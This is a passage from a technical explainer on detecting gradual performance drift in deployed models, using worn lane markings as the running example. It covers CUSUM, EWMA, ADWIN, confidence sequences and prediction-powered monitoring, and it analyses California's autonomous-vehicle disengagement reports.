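| ADWIN | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

CFPT's perfect score on links is based on only eight batches. Zero false alarms in three batches is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of over 60%, and zero in 20 with a rate of up to about 14%. DDM normally needs labels, so the researchers gave it the model's uncertainty instead, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

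The researchers also created every drift by drawing between 10% and 55% of a batch from unseen classes, such as new locations. The remaining batches contained only familiar classes. The detectors therefore had to distinguish harmful drift from no drift, which is easier than distinguishing it from harmless drift. Fading paint adds no new class, so these results don't show how well the detectors would work on worn roads. CFPT also relies on the deployed model's confident answers, and a model that is wrong in a consistent way would supply labels that the helper model could learn easily.

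### When the inputs look the same

Suppose a tenth of the images from a route show a pale stripe, which is always a worn lane line. Then the road agency moves the lanes, leaving scars that look exactly like the worn paint, and has not yet painted the new lines. The camera records the same images as before, the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, and alternative models agree with it as often as they did. But if the model was always right before, it is now wrong on a tenth of the images.

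Every label-free detector computes its result from the inputs and from models applied to them, so if the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, the result does too. A detector with a false alarm rate of 5% will therefore raise an alarm on 5% of batches after the lanes move, just as it did before. More inputs or a better model can't help, because the inputs contain no evidence of the change.

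Garg and colleagues prove a more general limit. Even with complete knowledge of the old data, the old labels and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary model's new accuracy without assumptions that fix the right answers for the new inputs. This applies even when the inputs visibly change. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, 90% of those patients cough, and so do 15% of the others. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone who coughs is right 86% of the time. Then the share of coughing patients rises from 30% to 45%. There are two possible explanations:

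- The clinic is attracting more people with coughs, each as likely to have pneumonia as before. The model's accuracy has fallen to 80%.
- An outbreak has doubled the share of patients with pneumonia to 40%, and the disease causes coughs as often as before. The model's accuracy has risen to 87%.

The new inputs are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates one correctly gets the other wrong. Label-free methods therefore have to assume an explanation. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for instance, limits its method to covariate shift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) concludes that a detector without labels can find only drift that changes the inputs, whether or not the right answers also change.

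Label-free monitoring can still be useful for concept drift because changes in the inputs often accompany it. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that input-only detectors rely on this. For example, roadworks usually bring cones, signs and fresh asphalt, which an input test can pick up even if it can't detect that a lane has moved. Once these are gone, the deployer has to rely on the works schedule or on some labels from the new layout.

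## Why do drift alarms miss slow change, and what catches it?

Many drift alarms miss slow change because they compare new data with recent data, which has drifted almost as far. A detector can catch slow change by comparing new data with a fixed reference window or by adding up small differences until they amount to clear evidence. Both methods apply to any signal a deployer can record over time, such as line contrast, the model's confidence or, where labels exist, its error rate.

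### How a sliding reference window absorbs drift

Suppose a fleet operator measures the contrast of lane lines in 200 images a week. As the paint fades, the average contrast shifts by 0.01 standard deviations a day, or 0.07 a week. Every Monday, software compares last week's average with that of the week before. With 200 images in each window, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the expected *z* (the difference divided by its standard error) is 0.07/0.1 = 0.7. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm only when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in about 11% of weeks.

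Without any wear, the same test would raise an alarm in 5% of weeks. Over ten weeks the operator can therefore expect about one alarm with wear and half an alarm without it, a difference too small to notice. After a year the contrast has moved 3.65 standard deviations, so hardly any line looks as it did at the start, but each weekly comparison still has only an 11% chance of raising an alarm.

If the operator keeps the first week as a fixed reference, the expected *z* grows by 0.7 every week and reaches 4.9 after seven weeks, when an alarm is almost certain. A longer reference reduces the sampling error. With a year of data from before the wear began, nearly all the remaining error comes from the new week, and the expected *z* after seven weeks rises to about 6.9.

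Collecting more images would also make the sliding comparison more sensitive. With 20,000 images a week, the expected *z* from one week to the next would be 7. But each alarm would show a step of 0.07 standard deviations, which looks too small to matter, and nobody would see the total for the year. A compromise is to use a trailing reference with a gap, comparing each week with the one 13 weeks earlier. This gives an expected *z* of 9.1 without the extra images, but it still misses drift that is too slow to show within 13 weeks.

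### Adding up small differences

The **cumulative sum** (CUSUM), which the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of how far each reading exceeds the baseline:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's *z* against a long fixed baseline, and the detector raises an alarm when *S*ₜ passes a threshold *h*. The allowance *k*, often 0.5, keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. *S*ₜ never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't offset later degradation. To catch a fall, such as fading contrast, the operator reverses the sign of *x*.

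An **exponentially weighted moving average** (EWMA) smooths the readings instead:

*E*ₜ = *λx*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*E*ₜ₋₁

With *λ* = 0.2, this week counts for 20% of the average, last week for 16% and the week before for 13%. When nothing has changed, the average has a standard deviation of √(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)), or one third, so a limit of three standard deviations is 1.0. The table shows the results of both methods on the fading lines, without random variation.

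| Week | Expected *z* | CUSUM (alarm above 5) | EWMA (alarm above 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 7.90 | 1.62 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 4 and the EWMA in week 3. In this example, a plain weekly test against the same baseline would be about as fast, because the shift grows by a full standard error every week. Accumulating evidence over several weeks helps more when the shift is small. If the paint faded by 0.07 standard deviations in one week and then stayed the same, the CUSUM would take about 10 weeks to raise an alarm, while a plain test with the same false alarm rate would take about a year.

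Khan and Sadaoui note that a low *λ* delays detection and a high one makes the average sensitive to noise. They cite 0.2 as a suggested value, but a lower value suits slower wear because it averages over more weeks.

**ADWIN** (adaptive windowing) needs no choice of window length. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as whether each prediction was wrong. After each new value it tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if the two averages differ by more than

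*ε* = √[ln(4*n*/*δ*) / (2*m*)], where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

*n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their sum, and *δ* sets how readily the detector raises false alarms. With *δ* = 0.002 and 2,000 cases split in half, the error rates of the two halves have to differ by about 12 percentage points to trigger an alarm. With 20,000 cases, 4 points are enough. The window grows while the data look stable, so a slow rise in errors has time to become detectable.

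After an alarm, ADWIN discards all the data from before the split, according to *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang et al., 2025). If the error rate has risen from 5% to 9%, the data from around 9% become the new reference, and the next alarm reflects only the rise since then. A deployer who wants to know the total loss has to store the original reference separately.

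The Drift Detection Method (DDM), another common detector, compares the model's running error rate with the lowest rate it has recorded. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that DDM can have trouble detecting very slow drift. A likely reason is that the running rate averages all cases since the last reset, so a long period with few errors dilutes recent ones.

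### The trade between delay and false alarms

**Detection delay** is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. For detectors that run continuously, statisticians usually measure the average time between false alarms instead of the false alarm rate. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but also delays real ones. The table shows this for the CUSUM with *k* = 0.5, using Siegmund's standard approximation.

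| Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a lasting shift of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 weeks (6.5 years) | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 938 weeks (18 years) | 10 weeks |
| 6 | 2,573 weeks (49 years) | 12 weeks |

Raising the threshold by one unit adds two weeks of delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) gives the general rule that, for a CUSUM given the distributions before and after the change, the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly.

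These figures assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the operator instead estimates it from only ten weeks of data, an error of one standard error in the wrong direction adds a small false excess to the CUSUM every week, and the average time between false alarms falls from 938 weeks to about 95. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) also reports false alarms arriving sooner than expected after a short calibration, because its signal occasionally took extreme values. Limits calculated from a model's own training data would be too tight, because a model fits those data unusually well. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), on 3D printing, takes its limits from reference data that were not used to fit the model.

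Setting an alarm threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms can delay detection too long. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for fairness, used a CUSUM to track a fairness gap between patients who had commercial insurance and those who had Medicaid or no insurance. It tried thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations on 48 runs with artificial drift, and none detected the drift in every run. In one cohort, the highest threshold produced no false alarms, but *KAISEN* cautions that a degraded model keeps scoring patients during the longer delay. The average delay also understates how long drift can go undetected, because it leaves out the runs in which no alarm came.

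The same trade-off appears across detectors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three detectors on the errors of a simple naive Bayes classifier, using a synthetic data stream with gradual drift.

| Detector | Average cases between false alarms | Average delay in cases | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
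| DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |

DDM raised the fewest false alarms and missed the most drifts. With a decision tree as the classifier, it raised a false alarm every 1,408 cases, about 170 times as often as with the original classifier. A deployer therefore can't rely on a published false alarm rate and has to measure the rate on its own model's signal.

### Why repeating an ordinary test produces false alarms

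An ordinary test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm to one in 20 for a single look at the data. If an operator runs the test every week for a year, nothing changes, and the weeks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem, because each test is another chance for an unlucky streak to trigger a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports a simulation that generated random results with a true average of 0.6 and recomputed an ordinary lower confidence bound as they arrived. The bound should have exceeded the true average in 10% of runs. It did when checked once, but under continuous monitoring the share of runs with at least one such error soon passed 10%.

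A simple correction is to divide the total error allowance among the repeated tests. One scheme gives the *i*-th test a share of 6/(*π*²*i*²), and these shares sum to one over an endless series of tests. With a total allowance of 5%, the first test runs at the 3% level, the tenth at 0.03% and the 52nd at 0.001%, which requires a *z* of about 4.2. This controls false alarms, but it ignores that successive tests share most of their data, so it is stricter than necessary and reacts late.

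**Anytime-valid** tests avoid this waste. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can check after every case and stop at any time or continue for years, while the overall chance of a false alarm stays below 5%.

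Each interval in a confidence sequence is somewhat wider than an ordinary confidence interval, so real drift is detected later. In *What Changed?* (2026), an anytime-valid test raised no false alarms, but its detection delay was 20% longer. The benchmark also included attempts to tune older detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanging data. No setting in the range tested achieved this for DDM or a variant of it. One setting did for the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, but the test then missed every drift in one group of test streams.

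### Tracking the error of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect harm directly, which requires labels for at least some live cases. Before deployment, the engineer measures the model's error on labelled data and computes an upper bound *U* on its true error. After deployment, software updates a lower bound *L*ₜ on the average error so far each time labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

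*L*ₜ > *U* + *ε*

where *ε* is the increase the deployer is willing to tolerate. The probability of ever raising an alarm while the average error stays within the tolerance is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. The method doesn't require the live data to follow a fixed distribution, so the guarantee also holds while conditions are drifting.

In one of the paper's simulations, the upper bound from 1,000 labelled cases was about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm then sounds only when the lower bound on live error is about 7.5 points above the measured error. More test data before deployment would narrow that margin.

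The researchers also tested a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Clean images triggered no alarm, and most of the distortions they tried did little harm. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently pushed the error past the tolerance, although people can still read shifted digits easily. An input test would probably have flagged several of the harmless distortions too.

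The method tracks the average error since deployment, so it detects slow degradation late. If errors rise steadily from the first day, the average rises half as fast, so it takes twice as long to pass the tolerance. The average responds even more slowly to a change that comes late. Suppose a model makes 5% errors for two years and then 15%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average passes 10% only after another two years.

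The remedy is to start new tests regularly, so that one always has a recent starting point, and to raise an alarm whenever any test signals a change. If each test has a false alarm probability of at most *δ* and a new one starts at every time step, the average time between false alarms is at least 1/*δ* steps. With *δ* = 0.01 and weekly steps, that is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also describes a monitor for harmful shifts. The monitor's expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows, so mild, slow decline takes longest to confirm.

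### Conformal martingales and the "new normal"

**Conformal test martingales** check continuously whether new cases still resemble earlier ones. The software gives each case a score, such as the size of the prediction error, and ranks that score among all the scores so far. The rank gives a *p*-value between 0 and 1, which is small when the newest case is unusually bad. If nothing has changed, all *p*-values are equally likely.

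The software then bets against that assumption, starting with one unit of imaginary money. One simple bet multiplies the money by 0.5/√*p* after each case, so a *p*-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5 and a *p*-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. If nothing has changed, the bet neither gains nor loses on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the software runs.

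This method misses slow drift for much the same reason that a sliding window does. The ranking includes recent cases, so each week's worse results make the next week's look less unusual. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran it 50 times on each of several simulated drifts, and it consistently detected only the sharp ones. It behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. Even after a successful bet, the money can shrink again as the changed data become what Podkopaev and Ramdas call the "new normal". The method is therefore better suited to detecting a sudden fault, such as a cracked lens, than a gradual one, such as fading paint.

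### Joining a few labels to many unlabelled cases

Labels are scarce, so a method that needs fewer of them can raise an alarm earlier for the same effort. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's method by letting a second model label the remaining cases. The few true labels then correct the second model's mistakes:

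*R̂* = *ηA* + (*B* − *ηC*)

*A* is the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled cases, measured against the second model's answers. *B* is its error rate on the labelled cases, measured against the true labels, and *C* is its error rate on those same cases, measured against the second model's answers. The weight *η* sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose the second model marks a lane detector's output wrong on 8% of the unlabelled images. On the labelled images, it marks 6% wrong and people mark 9% wrong. With *η* = 1, the estimate is 8 + (9 − 6) = 11%. The correction removes the second model's bias even if that model is inaccurate, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

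A poor second model affects the delay instead. Suppose both it and the true labels put the error rate at 10%, with 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one. If the correlation between the two sets of judgements is 0.8, the variance of the estimate is about half of that from labels alone. If the correlation is 0.4, the variance is 27% higher than with labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust *η* continuously using past data. Lowering *η* to about 0.4 in the second case would make the variance 15% lower than with labels alone. The combined estimate can also range more widely than a plain error rate, so it needs a more cautious bound, and the reduction in variance has to be large enough to offset this.

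The researchers gave their method one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to photographs, and a larger network supplied the labels. In the second, they gave a language model harder questions from step 200 on, and other language models supplied the labels.

| Task | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with labels alone | Alarm with both |
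|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The method shortened the delay by 20% in the photograph test and 12% in the question test. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm in the photograph test. When the deployed image model's own confidence replaced the second network, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 using labels alone. Better labellers shortened the delay more in the question test, where the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labeller and step 450 with the strongest.

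These savings are modest, and the experiments allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%. A stricter limit would lengthen every delay. The drifts also lasted hundreds of steps rather than years. But unlike label-free detectors, the method receives a few true labels at every step, so it can eventually detect a change in the right answers even when the inputs look the same, as when a road agency moves a lane. The labelled cases have to be a random sample, because if they come mostly from complaints or crashes, the correction will make the model look worse than it is.

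### Seasons and harmless change

The drawback of a fixed reference is that it flags every lasting difference, including seasonal ones. Suppose line contrast differs by 0.5 standard deviations between June and December, while wear lowers it by 0.1 a year. With 200 images a week, a June reference gives a *z* of 5 every December, even on a freshly painted road.

Comparing each period with the same period a year earlier removes most of the seasonal effect. The yearly loss of 0.1 then gives a *z* of 1 with one week of images, 2 with four weeks and about 3.6 with thirteen. The comparison requires at least a year of data, and one unusually wet June can still distort it. If the deployer records the conditions, it can compare data collected under similar ones. The carbon dioxide study in Switzerland did this by resampling each month to the same mix of temperatures, and a road operator could do it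 by comparing only dry midday images.

Harmless change is harder to remove from an input signal. One solution is to use the fixed reference only to decide when to investigate, then use labelled cases and a stated tolerance to decide whether the change is harmful. Another is to design the detector around the model's task, as D3M does using disagreement between models. The detector in *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari) splits the data into regions with a decision tree, gives more weight to regions where nearly all cases have the same label, and raises an alarm when enough of these regions change. But it tests only whether the spread of each feature has changed, so it could miss wear that lowers all contrasts by the same amount.

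A deployer can also reset the reference after confirming that a change is harmless. But repeated resets have the same problem as a sliding window, because ten changes that each look harmless can add up to a harmful one. Keeping the original reference as well lets the deployer measure the total change.

### Many features, many alarms

Monitoring more signals produces more false alarms. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5 raises a false alarm about every 938 weeks, while 100 independent charts together raise one about every nine weeks. Raising each chart's threshold to about 9.6 restores the original rate, but the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard error grows from 10 weeks to about 20. Like the Bonferroni correction, this higher threshold is stricter than necessary if the signals move together.

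An alternative is to combine the features into one number. The 3D-printing study smooths a set of signals with an exponentially weighted average, then measures how far the set has moved from its normal state, accounting for how the signals vary together. This leaves one alarm to manage, but when it goes off, someone has to find out which signal caused it.

Small samples can cause more false alarms than large numbers of features. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data in which nothing changed. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm.

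| Cases per day | Population stability index | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The population stability index is a raw distance compared with a fixed limit, here 0.2, regardless of sample size. With ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so a monitor that checks several features will nearly always find one above the limit. With 200 cases, that average falls to about 0.05.

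Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms but leads to missed drift. The paper's detailed counts for the unchanged month are the same with and without the correction, so they don't support the claim about false alarms. The study covers only one dataset.

### How detectors compare on gradual and sudden drift

Gradual drift was harder to detect than sudden drift in both broad benchmarks published in 2026. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then added one of four kinds of change at a random point. The change affected either all cases at once or a growing share of them. Most detectors scored lower when the change was gradual. The table shows each detector's average rank among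 the 14 across the four kinds of change, with 1 as the best.

| Detector | What it compares | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | short-term and long-term error | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| STEPD | recent and earlier accuracy | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| ADWIN | two parts of an adaptive window | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| GMA | exponentially weighted average | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| CUSUM | accumulated excess error | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| DDM | current and lowest error rate | 8.7 | 7.1 |
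| EWMA | exponentially weighted average | 10.7 | 11.7 |

GMA and EWMA smooth errors in a similar way but rank far apart, so threshold and tuning details can matter as much as the choice of method. Ranks only compare detectors with one another, so GMA's higher rank on gradual drift doesn't mean that it detects gradual drift more easily than sudden drift.

Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and also found that gradual drift was generally harder to detect. Part of the gap may come from their scoring, which gives no credit for alarms raised too long after the drift begins. Cerqueira and colleagues counted the permitted delay from the end of the transition instead, and still found gradual drift harder to detect.

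Khan and Sadaoui, by contrast, found EWMA among the best of its group on gradual drift. They retrained the classifier after each alarm and measured its performance rather than scoring the alarms themselves, so a false alarm did little harm and could even help by refreshing the model. A deployer who has to send a crew to inspect a road after each alarm should give more weight to benchmarks that count false alarms.

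None of these results transfers directly to a worn road. Shuffling removes seasonal patterns, and Cerqueira and colleagues leave out incremental drift, the kind that fading paint causes. Their test also assumes that the correct label arrives right after each prediction. Most importantly, the classifier in the benchmark keeps learning from those labels, so its error rate may rise only briefly as the data change. A frozen lane detector doesn't adapt, so its error rate should keep rising as the paint wears. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline might therefore do better on such a system than its middling rank suggests, but the benchmarks don't test that case.

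## What can California's disengagement records show about declining reliability?

California's records can show a large change in how often a company's test cars hand over to a human, but not whether worn roads or ageing sensors caused it. Month-to-month variation would hide a slow decline. From 2014 until April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report each **disengagement**, a switch from automated to human driving. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, although companies questioned their value.

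### What companies reported and what they left out

Under the old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a deactivation counted if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company reported once a year, listing the type of road for each disengagement, who had started it, and the facts behind it, including weather and road surface. The company also reported the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. Those miles are the **exposure**, the amount of use over which analysts count events.

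From December 2024 to November 2025, the last reporting year, test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Of these, 4.19 million were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The table shows totals for three robotaxi developers from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, compiled by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of the industry.

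| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.05 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 |

The three mileages and the driverless miles add up to nearly all of the 9 million miles, so the table probably covers only tests with a driver on board.

An outsider could see a decline like Nuro's in the records. Its disengagement rate was 0.49 per 1,000 miles in 2024 and tripled within a year. At the old rate it would have had about 77 disengagements instead of 244, a gap far too large to be chance. But the totals don't show the cause. Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, so it may have been testing different cars or harder routes. Its software could also have got worse, or its drivers could have become more cautious.

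The records omit simulation, private roads, tests outside California, and systems below Level 3, such as lane keeping assist. Level 3 is the lowest level on the industry's scale at which the system does all the driving while switched on. Tesla is also absent in recent years because it has logged no autonomous test miles with the state since 2019, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*.

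The most serious gap is that companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which allows them to run a commercial driverless service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, but the disengagement reports include none of its commercial miles. The records therefore stopped covering a system once it entered long-term service, when wear in its surroundings would have had time to build up.

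### Counting events against miles

A car that drives twice as far should disengage about twice as often even if it is just as reliable. Recurrent-event analysis accounts for this by treating disengagements as a process whose rate depends on the miles driven. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used the model

*λ*ᵢ(*t*) = *λ*₀(*t*) × *x*ᵢ(*t*)

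Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the distance car *i* drives on day *t*, in thousands of miles, and *λ*₀(*t*) is the number of disengagements per 1,000 miles at that time. If *λ*₀ is 0.1, a car that drives 3,000 miles in a month would be expected to have 0.3 disengagements. A rising *λ*₀ means that reliability is declining. Because companies reported only monthly mileage, the researchers assumed that each car drove the same distance every day of the month.

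The model was applied to four companies from December 2017, when the reports began to give exact dates, to November 2019. The four included Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company, and Pony AI, which develops automated cars in several countries.

| Company | Cars | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
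| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | 0.6 throughout |

Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is the least certain, because all its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day.

The choice of curve also affects whether declining reliability can be detected. The researchers fitted three standard curves from software engineering, where programmers find and fix faults over time. The Musa-Okumoto curve allows only a falling or constant rate, while the Gompertz and Weibull curves can rise for a while but must eventually fall towards zero. The Musa-Okumoto curve fitted Zoox best, with its shape parameter at the limit where the rate is constant, but a slowly rising rate would have produced the same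 flat line.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a spline, a curve made of joined pieces, which can rise or fall at any point. It showed the same general trends with more fluctuation, but Zoox had too few cars for a precise estimate. Of these models, the spline is the best one to start with when looking for wear.

### Why Waymo's apparent improvement disappears

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements in 2026 with a simpler model that an operator could easily reproduce. It uses each company's monthly totals:

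*N*ₘₜ ~ Poisson(exp(*α*ₘ + *β*ₘ*t*) × *x*ₘₜ)

*N*ₘₜ is the number of disengagements at company *m* in month *t*, *x*ₘₜ is its mileage, and *β*ₘ is the monthly slope. A slope of −0.021, for instance, means that disengagements per mile fall by about 2.1% a month.

A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo had about nine disengagements a month, so chance alone should typically move the count by about three. The variance of the actual counts was 2.03 times what the model predicts, which is called overdispersion. Pan and colleagues allowed for it by multiplying the standard error of the slope by √2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. The slope had been 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance, and was now 1.3 below.

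In the table, the last column extends each slope and its 95% range to two years.

| Company | Monthly change in rate | Variance relative to the model | Plausible change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 2.03 | 72% fall to 28% rise |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.09 | 90% fall to 69% fall |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 2.99 | 99% fall to 78% fall |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 1.12 | 59% fall to 257% rise |

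Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure. Waymo probably did too, but its data are compatible with a modest decline. Pan and colleagues recommend that it keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Zoox's rate could have fallen by more than half or more than tripled.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra variation could come from clusters of bad months, changes in the fleet, or a different mix of routes. Their method widens the margin of error but doesn't identify the cause. Hong and colleagues found almost no difference between cars within each company, which suggests a cause that affects a whole fleet at once, such as a software release. But Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each, too few to reveal small differences between them.

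Slow wear would be very hard to see in such data. Suppose fading paint raised Waymo's disengagement rate by 10% a year while the software stayed the same. The monthly slope would be 0.008, half its standard error. With the same monthly mileage and variation, a test would need about six years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### How much depends on the test driver

In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a US Department of Transportation study, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) examined 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. Test drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, often as a precaution, because companies told them to take over whenever they had doubts. The number of disengagements therefore depends on how much drivers trust the car as well as on how well it performs. Drivers who get used to a car wandering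 slightly on worn roads may take over less often even as the car gets worse.

Companies also counted disengagements differently. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and left out disengagements where the simulation showed no harm. This is one reason to distrust comparisons between companies, and the DMV also says the reports were not meant for such comparisons. A change to the simulator could also change Waymo's rate without any change on the road.

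The annual totals depend heavily on who is testing. Reports fell from 8,216 in 2022 to 6,562 in 2023 because Apple's fell from 5,982 to 3,194. Everyone else's rose by half, from 2,234 to 3,368. The mix of roads also changed, with ordinary streets falling from 60% to 24% of the reports that gave a road type.

### What studies of the causes found

The old rule did not give companies a list of causes to choose from, so each wrote its own descriptions. Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the descriptions were distinct. In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) found 312 unique descriptions among 6,584 reports from 2023, most of them following company templates. One template gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which could mean a faded lane line or many other things.

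Researchers therefore had to categorise the texts themselves. The table also includes a study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, which Khan and colleagues summarise, and *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* by Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025).

| Study | Records | Started by a human | Largest category | Surroundings or other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 75% | Planning, 35% | 12% |
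| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2019–2022 | 77% | Operator takeover, 39% | 16% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022 | 89% | Planning, about 30% | 2% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2023 | 84% | Prediction, about 30% | 1% |

The last column varies mostly because the studies define their categories differently. Boggs and colleagues list poor lane markers under the environment, while Khan and colleagues count trouble with road lines mainly as a perception or localisation failure. A disengagement at the same faded line could therefore be classed as environmental in one study and as a vehicle failure in the other. The largest category in Kohanpour and colleagues' study, operator takeover, is not a cause.

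Boggs and colleagues also had to discard about 147,000 of 159,840 reports because two companies used uniform wording. The study's percentages therefore describe the companies that wrote more varied reports, and those companies may have had different problems from the other two.

Both studies of the 2023 records point to wrong predictions of what other road users will do as the main problem. Ward attributed 1,926 disengagements to them, and Khan and colleagues 1,980. About 1,900 of the disengagements that Khan and colleagues counted came from Apple, where prediction accounted for 60% of 3,194 reports. It accounted for only about 2% of the reports from all other companies. The agreement between the studies therefore shows that both read Apple's descriptions in the same way, and is little evidence about automated driving in general.

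Trends in the categories can also mislead. Reports that Khan and colleagues classified as perception problems with lane detection rose from 37 in 2022 to 326 in 2023. The researchers noticed that companies had changed the prompts their drivers used to describe disengagements and that new companies had joined, so the rise may not reflect fading paint. The repeated texts also make automatic classification look more accurate than it is. A large language model put 95% of the 2023 reports in the same category as the human reviewers, but it matched them on only about three quarters of the distinct descriptions.

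### How better software can hide worse roads

Software updates can offset the effect of wear, and the disengagement records show only the combined result. In Pan and colleagues' model, the two slopes simply add up:

*β* = *β*(software) + *β*(surroundings)

Cruise's disengagement rate fell by 7.0% a month. This would happen if its software improved by 7.0% a month on unchanged roads, or if the software improved by 7.7% a month while road wear raised the rate by 0.8% a month, or 10% a year. More data of the same kind would measure the combined effect more precisely, but would never separate the effect of the software from that of the roads.

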